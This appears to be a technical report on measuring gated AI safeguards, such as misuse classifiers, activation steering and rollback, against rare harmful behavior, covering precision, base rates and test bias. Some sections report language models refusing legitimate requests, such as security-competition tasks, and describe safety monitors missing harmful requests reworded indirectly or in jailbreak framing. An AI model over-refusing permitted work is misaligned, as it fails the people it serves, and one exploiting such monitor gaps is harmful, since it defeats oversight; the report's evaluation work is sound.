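# Evaluating gated safety interventions when the targeted behavior is rare

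## How a gated intervention works and what can happen to each case

A gated safety intervention is an AI safeguard that acts on only some cases. It has two parts, a gate and a fix. The gate is a detector that examines each case and flags those that look harmful. The fix is what the system does with a flagged case. It may refuse to answer, rewrite the answer, alter the model's internal computation, try again, or hand the case to another model. Developers of chat assistants use these safeguards against serious but uncommon behavior, such as helping someone build a weapon or encouraging a user's delusion.

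The gate and the fix are hard to evaluate separately, because the result depends on both which cases the gate flags and whether the fix improves them. The rarity of the targeted behavior makes evaluation harder still, because nearly everything that passes through the gate in ordinary use is harmless.

A weak gate can delay a product's release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on November 30, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson's article conflates this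 pause with a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, makes clear that these are separate decisions, and models already on the market stay available. The quoted passage doesn't give a numerical standard. To set one, a company would have to choose which errors to count and over what traffic.

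### From input to final answer

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant to draft an email to a bank's customers, then asks for a version that appears to come from the bank and requests their passwords. Without the intervention, the model would write it. The gate computes a score from the conversation, the draft reply, or the model's activations (the numbers the network calculates while producing each word). If the score is below a threshold the developers chose, the user receives the model's answer unchanged. If it is above, the gate flags the conversation and a fix runs, such as rewriting the reply or passing the request to a second model. The result may be acceptable, such as a refusal, but it may also be a usable phishing email if the rewrite changes too little or the second model also complies.

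Suppose a bank employee asks for a genuine notice reminding customers to update their addresses. The request is fine, but the gate may flag it because it resembles the bad one. A fix that refuses leaves the employee with nothing, but one that passes the request to another competent model may produce an equally good notice, and the employee may never realize there was a false alarm.

Developers can make false alarms more or less common by moving the threshold. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests that its classifiers block out of caution, and made this margin larger for its model Claude Fable 5 than for earlier ones. With a larger margin, the classifiers block more benign requests and let fewer dangerous ones through.

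In this report, a case is harmful if the model would show the targeted behavior without the intervention, and benign if it would not. A request for nerve-gas instructions that the model would refuse anyway is therefore benign, because the intervention has nothing to prevent. The same conversation can be harmful with one model and benign with its successor. Because models usually sample their answers with some randomness, a conversation may also produce the targeted behavior on some attempts and not on others. The simple accounting ignores this and treats every case as either harmful or benign.

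### Common designs

The simplest design is a classifier followed by a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for user inputs and another for the model's output as it is generated, either of which can block the exchange. A screen that takes little compute can also come before a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a simple probe of the model's activations escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Rerouting sends a flagged request elsewhere. For example, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5 passing biology requests to the less capable Opus 5.

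Conditional steering works inside the model, using a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards some behavior, such as refusing, when added to its activations. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) pairs this vector with a condition vector, and the system steers only when the activations match the condition closely enough. In rollback and retry, the system deletes the last stretch of an answer and generates it again. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) holds the most recent words of a reply in a buffer while a guard model checks them. If the guard model flags them, the system erases the buffer, returns the model to its earlier state and regenerates the passage using a corrective method, up to a set number of attempts.

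Cascades and multiple fixes both complicate the counting. In a cascade, a flag from the lightweight first screen only triggers another check, so the flag rate is the share of traffic flagged by the whole cascade, not the share the first screen escalates. One gate may also control several fixes. Anthropic explains on a help page about its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models that some higher-risk requests fall back to a less capable model while others are blocked outright. A single repair rate for that system would average over two different treatments.

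### Why the fix does not run on everything

Applying a safety fix to every response, without a gate, can ruin responses that didn't need it. Hu and colleagues tested roughly this with contrastive decoding, which runs a second model with an unsafe prompt alongside the main one and lowers the main model's score for each word in proportion to the unsafe model's score for it. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and the prompts came from BeaverTails, a safety benchmark. As the method's strength rose from zero to its maximum, harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of responses that had needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to nearly zero.

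They then put the same fix, at the same maximum strength, behind a gate with rollback. Harmful responses fell further, to 4.57%, and overall quality, measured as a win rate against answers from GPT-4o, was 49.63, compared with 0.01 for the ungated version. Quality would be expected to improve because the gate leaves most answers alone. The improvement in safety is more surprising and may be partly due to the repeated checks and retries, which the ungated version lacked. Contrastive decoding at full strength is an unusually blunt fix, so the difference between gated and ungated results may not be the same size for gentler fixes.

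Steering has the same problem in a milder form. Steering every prompt towards refusal makes the model refuse harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* steers only when a condition is met. *GAPS* (Haider, 2026) goes further by gating individual neurons, steering each one only when its activation fits the undesired concept better than the desired one. The aim is to disturb less of the model even when an intervention is warranted.

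The other reason is that intervening takes computing time, whether for a retry or a call to a second model. In Hu and colleagues' system, each intervention also makes the user wait for another buffer of text. The gate takes computing time too, and it has to run on every case. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifier system added 23.7% to the computation required. This is a large part of why first-stage screens that need little computation are appealing.

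### What counts as one case

A rate can be a share of messages, conversations, users or whole runs of an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps), and the choice can change the number several times over. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The share of users can be higher because someone who sends a hundred messages in a week counts if just one of them shows such signs. OpenAI also gave 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages for suicidal thinking, but the unit doesn't fully explain that gap, because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit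 signs and ideation.

Errors by the gate accumulate in a similar way. Suppose a gate wrongly flags 0.1% of benign messages, and its errors are independent of each other. A benign conversation of ten messages then has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag:

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

For an agent run of 200 steps, the chance is about 18%. In practice errors probably cluster, because an odd conversation tends to stay odd, and clustering would make the chance per conversation lower than this calculation gives. Still, the same false-positive rate means a very different experience for the user depending on whether it is measured per message or per agent run.

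Larger units can also contain harm that smaller ones do not show. OpenAI, writing about a later change to ChatGPT, notes that signals of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. Someone labeling each message separately might find nothing wrong, even though the whole conversation plainly calls for a different response.

An average over all traffic can also hide how concentrated an intervention is. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a plan by Anthropic to use methods such as steering vectors to make Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier language models. Anthropic, which later reversed the plan, expected the intervention to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent only a proportional share of traffic, the intervention would have affected at least 30% of their requests. They may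 well have been heavier users than average, which would lower that figure, but it would probably still be far above 0.03%.

### Six outcomes and the rates they define

Once the unit is settled, each case ends in exactly one of six ways.

| Outcome | Symbol | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and missed | M | The gate did not flag the case, and the harmful answer went out |
| Harmful and repaired | R | The gate flagged the case, and the fix made the result acceptable |
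| Harmful and not repaired | U | The gate flagged the case, but the result was still harmful |
| Benign and passed | P | The gate did not flag the case, and the ordinary answer went out |
| Benign and flagged unharmed | S | The gate flagged the case wrongly, but the result was no worse |
| Benign and damaged | D | The gate flagged the case wrongly, and the fix made the result worse |

The grader, the person or model that labels outcomes for the evaluation, decides which row a case belongs in. The grader is separate from the gate, even when the same kind of model does both jobs.

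Let N be the total number of cases, the sum of all six rows. The rates are then as follows.

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful: (M + R + U) / N.
- The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the gate flags: (R + U) / (M + R + U).
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that the gate flags: (S + D) / (P + S + D).
- The flag rate is the share of all cases that the gate flags, rightly or wrongly: (R + U + S + D) / N.
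- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: (R + U) / (R + U + S + D).
- The repair rate is the share of correctly flagged cases that the fix makes acceptable: R / (R + U).
- The damage rate is the share of wrongly flagged cases that the fix makes worse: D / (S + D).

Residual harm is M + U, the number of harmful cases that remain harmful after the pipeline has run. Dividing it by N gives the rate of harm across all traffic, and dividing it by M + R + U gives the share of the original harm that remains.

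Published reports do not always distinguish these quantities. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% as a flag rate, the share of all production queries that their system would have refused. Anthropic's summary of the same work presents 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is a false-positive rate. The two rates are close if nearly all the flagged queries were harmless, but if most were harmful, the false-positive rate would be well under 0.05%.

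### A million conversations

Consider a chat service that handles 1,000,000 conversations, with the conversation as the unit. The inputs are:

- prevalence: 1 in 1,000
- true-positive rate: 90%
- false-positive rate: 1%
- repair rate: 70%
- damage rate: 5%

That gives 1,000 harmful conversations and 999,000 benign ones. The gate flags 900 of the harmful conversations and 9,990 of the benign ones, and the fix acts only on those 10,890.

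| Outcome | Calculation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and missed | 1,000 × 10% | 100 |
| Harmful and repaired | 900 × 70% | 630 |
| Harmful and not repaired | 900 × 30% | 270 |
| Benign and passed | 999,000 × 99% | 989,010 |
| Benign and flagged unharmed | 9,990 × 95% | 9,490 |
| Benign and damaged | 9,990 × 5% | 500 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 |

These are expected counts, and the last two outcomes involve rounding by half a conversation.

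The figures for the gate are realistic. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 assessed the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones. A stronger classifier did the grading, so both percentages measure agreement with that classifier and are affected by its errors. A prevalence of 1 in 1,000 is of the same order as OpenAI's figures for weekly users, but those count users who show signs of distress however ChatGPT responded, so cases where it responded badly would be rarer.

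The repair and damage rates are assumptions, and they describe a fairly gentle fix, such as a rewrite or a transfer to a nearly equal model. Of the conversations the gate caught, outright refusal would repair almost every harmful one and damage almost every benign one.

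## Precision when the behavior is rare

The gate catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 1% of benign ones. In the million conversations, it flags 10,890, of which 900 are harmful. Its precision is therefore 8.3%, so about eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. On a test set where half the conversations were harmful, the same gate's precision would be 98.9%.

### Deriving precision from the gate's error rates

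Precision depends on three numbers: the prevalence p, the true-positive rate T and the false-positive rate F. A share pT of all cases is both harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − p)F is both benign and flagged. Together they make up the flag rate. Bayes' rule, the theorem for reversing a conditional probability, converts the chance that the gate flags a harmful case (T) into the chance that a flagged case is harmful:

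precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds. Before the gate runs, the odds that a case is harmful are p to 1 − p, and a flag multiplies them by T/F:

odds after a flag = p / (1 − p) × T / F

For the running gate, T/F is 90, so a flag always multiplies the odds of harm by 90. Whether harm is then likely depends on the odds before the flag.

| Prevalence | Odds before a flag | Odds after a flag | Harmful cases flagged per million | Benign cases flagged per million | Precision |
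|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 1 to 11.1 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 111 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Between the last two rows, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the traffic is benign in both, but the number of true alarms falls tenfold, so precision falls too. When harm is this rare, precision is roughly pT/F, so a threefold error in estimating prevalence causes about a threefold error in estimating precision.

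Precision can also fall without any change to the gate. If developers train a safer model that produces half as many harmful answers to the same traffic, the gate's precision drops from 8.3% to just over 4%. Someone watching only precision might conclude that the gate had got worse.

The calculation assumes that T and F stay the same when prevalence changes. They often don't, since real harmful cases may be harder to recognize than the ones in a test, but even if they did, the gate would lose precision as prevalence fell.

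### How low the false-positive rate has to be

Developers can also start from the precision they want and work backwards. If q is the target precision, then

F = T × p / (1 − p) × (1 − q) / q

For half of all flags to be correct, q must be 0.5, which makes the last factor equal to 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a true-positive rate of 90%, the false-positive rate F must then be at most about 0.09%, an eleventh of the running gate's rate. For 90% of flags to be correct, F must be at most about 0.01%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, both limits are ten times lower.

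Catching more of the harmful cases raises precision much less than reducing false positives does. If the gate caught every harmful case and still wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations, its precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting its false-positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 90% of harmful cases would raise precision to 47%. The true-positive rate can rise only from 90% to 100%, whereas the false-positive rate can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. Raising the gate's threshold improves precision as long as the false-positive rate falls by a larger proportion than the true-positive rate.

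Even a false-positive rate near 1% can mean low precision when harmful prompts are rare. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) introduces HERALD, a safety classifier that follows how signs of harmful intent develop through a language model's layers. Averaged over seven benign benchmarks, its false-positive rate ranged from 1.1% to 1.4% across four underlying models. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were harmful, a classifier with those rates would have a precision of only about 7% to 8%, even if it caught every harmful prompt.

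False-alarm rates also varied widely around the averages. HERALD raised no false alarms on the mathematics and coding benchmarks, but on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, it wrongly flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of prompts, depending on the underlying model. At a false-alarm rate of 6.1%, precision could not exceed 1.6%. A chat service whose traffic looks more like Alpaca than like school mathematics will probably have a false-alarm rate closer to 6.1%.

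A gate's flag rate can be used to quickly check claims about the gate. Precision multiplied by the flag rate equals pT, since both are the share of all cases that are harmful and flagged. The classifier system of Cunningham and colleagues, described earlier, flagged 0.05% of production queries. If 1 in 1,000 of those queries were harmful, the system could have caught at most half of the harmful ones, even if every flag had been correct. The dangerous requests it was built for are probably much rarer than that, in which case the flag rate alone would not prevent the system from catching all of them.

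### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging what an alarm means without considering how common the thing it detects is. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this idea to software that monitors computers for break-ins. It begins with a medical example in which a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

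Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. Each day it produced 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of system activity) and suffered two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. So 20 records in a million contained traces of an intrusion, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. One security officer, probably with other duties, had to respond to the alarms.

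With these assumptions, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson also considered an officer who could tolerate 100 false alarms a day. If the records are grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, that allows a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and only about 2% of the alarms would be real even with perfect detection. The running gate would have an even lower precision at his prevalence, about 0.18%.

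He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions. He recommended judging false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than the number of harmless events that could have set off an alarm. By that standard, the running gate's "1%" becomes 11 false alarms for every true one, which gives a much better idea of what reviewers of its flags would face.

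The absence of an alarm, by contrast, is nearly always right, but mostly because the behavior is rare. In the running example, 99.99% of the conversations that the gate does not flag are benign, compared with 99.9% of all conversations.

Axelsson compared his requirement with published results for real detectors, choosing the most favorable figure wherever a study gave a range. The detectors that looked for unusual behavior had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close to meeting his requirement. But he suspected that one of the main evaluations understated the false-alarm rate, because its designers had apparently varied the attacks between training and testing but not the ordinary background traffic.

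Axelsson acknowledged that his figures for the installation were assumptions, so the limit of 1 in 100,000 is not a general standard. How many false alarms the officer would tolerate is also uncertain. Axelsson found no experiments on false alarms in intrusion detection, and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. An automatic fix doesn't rely on an operator trusting the gate, so whether low precision is acceptable depends more on what the fix does to benign cases.

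### Why common scores hide the problem

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the gate classifies correctly, is almost useless when the behavior is rare. The gate in the running example classifies about 99.0% of the million conversations correctly, but a gate that never flagged anything would do better, at about 99.9%.

Testing on equal numbers of harmful and benign cases removes that absurdity but can still favor the wrong gate. Suppose a second gate catches 95% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. Its accuracy on the balanced set is 95.0%, against 94.5% for the running gate. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is also higher, at 0.95 against 0.94. In the million conversations, however, it would raise 49,950 false alarms instead of 9,990, and its precision would be 1.9% instead of 8.3%. Even the running gate's F1 would fall from 0.94 to 0.15. A balanced test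 gives equal weight to a percentage point of false alarms and a percentage point of missed harm, although in this traffic the first is 9,990 conversations and the second is 10.

The area under the ROC curve has a different weakness: it barely reflects performance at very low false-positive rates. An ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Prevalence doesn't affect it. But the area covers every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and the part below 0.1% can contribute at most 0.001 out of a maximum of 1. One gate might catch 80% of harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 0.09%, and another only 10%. If their curves were the same from 0.1% upwards, their areas would differ by less than 0.001. Axelsson had to end the horizontal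 axis of one chart at 0.01% to make the relevant part of the curves visible.

A better score for a gate against rare harm is its true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.01%. Developers can work out the appropriate false-positive rate from the prevalence they expect and the precision they need. Measuring this score takes many benign test cases, but it lets developers compare gates at thresholds they might use.

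This choice of score can reverse a ranking. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared language models with reasoning on and off at detecting unsafe text and hallucinations (false statements made up by a model). Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but under strict limits on false positives, the same models caught more cases with reasoning off. A team choosing by accuracy would have picked the worse detector for rare harm and used more computation. The models are more than a year old, so current ones may not show the same pattern.

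Another option is to report precision at a stated prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, uses the formula above to calculate precision at a prevalence relevant to deployment, based on the true- and false-positive rates measured in the test. It also reports the share of harmful cases missed, which is necessary because a gate can achieve high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases. The calculated precision depends on the assumed prevalence being accurate, but anyone with a better estimate can redo the calculation.

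### Offline and online precision in OpenAI's image classifier

A recent example is a classifier that OpenAI released in November to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) evaluates it both offline, on a stored test set, and online, and has a section on interpreting precision in the online evaluation. ROOST, which makes free safety tools for online platforms, has built the classifier into its review software. Its *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says the card explains why precision on real traffic can look very different from precision on a held-out test set.

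Prevalence alone could produce a large gap of this kind. Anyone who knows how many positive cases the test set contained can use the odds form to convert an offline precision into an expected online one. Suppose a classifier has 95% precision on a set in which 20% of images are positive. The odds that an image is positive are 1 to 4 before a flag and 19 to 1 after it, so T/F is 76. On traffic where 1 image in 1,000 is positive, the same classifier would have a precision of about 7%.

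In an online test, OpenAI compared its new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). By OpenAI's estimate, the new classifier would raise 48% fewer flags and still catch about as many abusive images. The images it flagged were about twice as likely to be abusive as those the old tool flagged. The two figures are consistent, because catching the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

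This is a useful way to compare two gates because both face the same traffic and the comparison doesn't require knowing how common the behavior is. It doesn't give either gate's precision, but if all the old tool's correct flags fit within the 52% that remained, roughly half or more of its flags were wrong.

Early results from other companies vary widely. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, since the first covers only high-confidence flags and the second depends on the company's policy for banning users as well as on whether the flag was right. Even if both measured precision at the same threshold, a prevalence about eight times higher at fal would be enough to explain the difference.

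These precision figures don't show which images the classifier missed, but offline tests can for the images they contain. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights the card's results by race. The main signal caught about 61.3% of positive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. If the test set is representative, the classifier is more likely to miss abuse of Black children, and a platform that tracked only precision could easily fail to notice.

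## What tests full of harmful cases can and cannot show

A random sample of 10,000 conversations from the running example would contain only about 10 harmful ones. With so few, a gate that catches 70% of harmful cases could easily look as good as one that catches 90%. Finding 500 harmful conversations by random sampling would require labeling about half a million. Developers therefore usually collect harmful cases separately, for example from public benchmarks or from testers who attack the model, and add a similar number of benign ones.

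Oversampling harmful cases doesn't bias the true-positive rate, because that rate is calculated only from harmful cases. If the gate flags 450 of 500 harmful test cases, the estimate is 90% whether the test also contains 500 benign cases or 5 million. The false-positive rate likewise depends only on the benign cases. Precision and any score averaged over the whole test, such as accuracy, depend on how many cases of each kind the developers included. Medical researchers face the same limit when they recruit sick and healthy people separately. According to UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, separate sampling can't provide information about how likely disease is, either before or after a test result.

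### Reweighting by prevalence

Developers can weight test cases to match the share of harmful cases in real traffic. If harmful cases make up a share t of the test and a share p of real traffic, each harmful test case gets the weight p/t and each benign one gets (1 − p)/(1 − t). On a balanced test of 1,000 cases, the gate in the running example flags 450 harmful cases and 5 benign ones, a precision of 98.9%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the weights are 0.002 for harmful cases and 1.998 for benign ones. The weighted flags are 0.9 harmful and 9.99 benign, so precision is 8.3%, matching the precision formula.

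This correction assumes that the gate's scores for harmful cases have the same distribution in the test as in real traffic, and that the same is true for benign cases. That fails if the harmful test cases are unusually blatant, or if the benign ones are unusually alarming or unusually bland. Reweighting can't fix this, because it gives every case in a class the same weight, which leaves the mix within the class unchanged.

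### Spectrum bias

In medicine, the error that comes from an unrepresentative mix of patients is called spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in 1978, before it had that name. They observed that a study could misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it included too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect" because a test's performance naturally varies from one group of people to another.

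Their explanation is that many diseases lie on a continuum and tests make most of their mistakes near the cutoff. A pregnancy test, for example, would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community. Most women at the clinic are either definitely pregnant or there to accompany someone who is, while the community includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

They also give a hypothetical example in which correcting for prevalence isn't enough. A doctor reads a study of a test for bacterial infection that compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopedic clinic. The study reports that the test is right for 97% of people in each group. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, so the doctor calculates that a positive result will be correct 78% of the time. A second study,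 of the general population, where prevalence is also 10%, finds that the test catches 72% of infections and correctly clears 92% of everyone else, so a positive result is correct only 50% of the time. The first estimate was too high, even though the doctor used the right prevalence, because the first study compared patients who were too easy to tell apart.

In one of their simulations, the whole population becomes healthier, so fewer people have the disease and more of those who do are borderline cases. The diagnostic test then misses a larger share of the sick and wrongly flags a smaller share of the healthy. A safety gate's error rates might change in the same way when it moves from a test full of harmful and alarming cases to ordinary traffic. The safety test would then underestimate missed harm and overestimate false alarms. But the direction of the change depends on which cases the developers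 chose.

### Benign cases that look alarming

Suppose a gate wrongly flags 0.2% of ordinary benign prompts and 20% of benign prompts that look alarming, such as a novelist's question about poisons. If half of a test's benign prompts are of each kind, the false-positive rate on the test is 10.1%. If only 1% of benign traffic looks alarming, the rate in use is about 0.4%:

0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.4%

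The test overstates false alarms by a factor of 25. The table applies the same two rates to the million conversations, 1,000 of which are harmful, with a true-positive rate of 90%.

| Share of benign cases that look alarming | False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 1,998 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 3,976 | 18% |
| 4% | 1.0% | 9,910 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 100,899 | 0.9% |

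A test with no benign prompts that look alarming would instead undercount false alarms, missing half of those that occur when 1% of benign traffic looks alarming. A false-positive rate of 1% for the running gate would mean that about 4% of benign traffic looks alarming.

Developers who measure the two rates separately can weight them to match their own traffic. They still have to estimate what share of their benign traffic looks alarming, and the result is sensitive to that estimate. If the share were 2% instead of 1%, the false-positive rate would be 0.6% instead of 0.4%. Tests that replay real conversations, like OpenAI's, don't need this estimate because the benign cases already come in the right proportions.

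XSTest is a widely used source of prompts that look alarming. Röttger and colleagues built it to measure over-refusal, the tendency of models to refuse harmless requests. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes it as pairing safe prompts that contain sensitive words, such as a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer, with unsafe ones. Of its 450 prompts, 250 are safe, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) calculates the over-refusal rate from those alone.

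An XSTest score therefore estimates something like the 20% in the example. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its gate, Arbiter, wrongly flags 4.80% of safe XSTest prompts. If 1% of a service's benign traffic resembled XSTest, those prompts would add only about 0.05 percentage points to Arbiter's overall false-positive rate. The rest of that rate would depend on how Arbiter handled ordinary prompts.

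Ordinary prompts alone can be just as misleading. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested several defenses on benchmarks of science questions, mathematics and coding. With two of them, Self-Reminder and RPO, the model refused fewer than 1% of these prompts on average. But on XSTest, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model's. The undefended model already refused 12% of the XSTest prompts, so the increase measures a defense's effect better than the total refusal rate does.

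How much this matters depends on who uses the service. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber-defense competition, where every request was legitimate. The language models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of those that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without such words. These were the models' own refusals, but a gate that reacts to the same vocabulary would also flag legitimate requests. For a company that sells tools to security teams, a test in which half the prompts look alarming might be quite realistic.

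"Alarming" is also too broad a category for some gates. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested detectors that read a model's activations. One set of benign prompts consisted of everyday instructions with a word or two changed to sound violent or criminal. Another put harmless requests inside the elaborate framing used in jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged no more of the first set than the model itself refused. At that threshold, a simple probe flagged 59% of the jailbreak-style benign prompts, while the model refused only 4%. The probe's training data included many alarming-sounding but harmless requests, but that evidently didn't teach it to ignore jailbreak framing.

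Real benign conversations can be harder than synthetic ones for a detector to distinguish from attacks. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) compared 537 human-written jailbreak conversations with two sets of benign ones: 183 that a language model had generated on topics such as cooking and travel, and 2,000 real chats from the public WildChat dataset. With the same attacks and detector, the area under the ROC curve was 0.98 for the synthetic set and 0.76 for the real one. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

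That 90.9% isn't an estimate for WildChat as a whole. Sheta and colleagues left out conversations with a single user turn and matched the rest to the attacks by length, whereas most of the synthetic conversations had only two turns. They also kept some WildChat conversations containing jailbreak templates in the benign set, as part of real traffic. Even so, a developer who set the threshold on the synthetic set would probably have had to switch the detector off on the first day of use.

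### Harmful cases that are easy to recognize

Blatant test cases can inflate the true-positive rate by a similar amount. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, without changing the intent. Each gate used a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, flagged 99% and 40%.

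The wording also affected Gemma-4-31B-IT, the model that the gates were protecting. It answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. (Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts.) Most of the answers were harmful, so the indirect versions weren't simply milder requests.

The model refused nearly all of the blunt requests without a gate. Those refused requests count as benign here, so a true-positive rate measured on them is little evidence of the gate's value. Llama Guard 3 caught 4% of the 340 indirect requests that the model answered. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a true-positive rate of 94% would give a precision of 8.6%, while one of 4% would give 0.4%. Real harmful traffic presumably contains a mixture of wordings, so the precision for a service like this would probably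 be between those two figures. Before they calculate a true-positive rate, developers can at least run each test request through the model several times without the gate and set aside those it always refuses.

Public benchmarks may also overstate a gate's performance because its developers may have trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on 1,300 published prompts but 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts used professional-sounding framing, while the published ones were openly harmful. The comparison therefore can't show whether the score dropped because the new wording was harder, because the gate had seen the published prompts in training, or both.

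### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much better a gate performs when it has been trained on data from the same source as its test cases. The study combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as an email for an AI agent to read. The gates were linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations.

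Researchers usually test such a classifier by cross-validation. They split the pooled data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Examples from every dataset then appear in both training and testing. Fomin instead left out each dataset in turn (17 in all, after he merged two similar ones), trained on the rest, and tested on the one left out, so the test prompts came from a source that was not in the training data.

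With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four models, the fall ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset but from 94.5% to 69.1% on another.

A probable cause is that the classifiers partly learned to recognize datasets instead of attacks. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so anything that identified one of them, such as the layout of an email, also revealed whether the prompt was malicious. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% to 97% of the time. But this can't be the only cause, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that each contained a fair number of both malicious and benign prompts. Fomin tried seven remedies, including removing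 the information that identified datasets, and none closed the gap.

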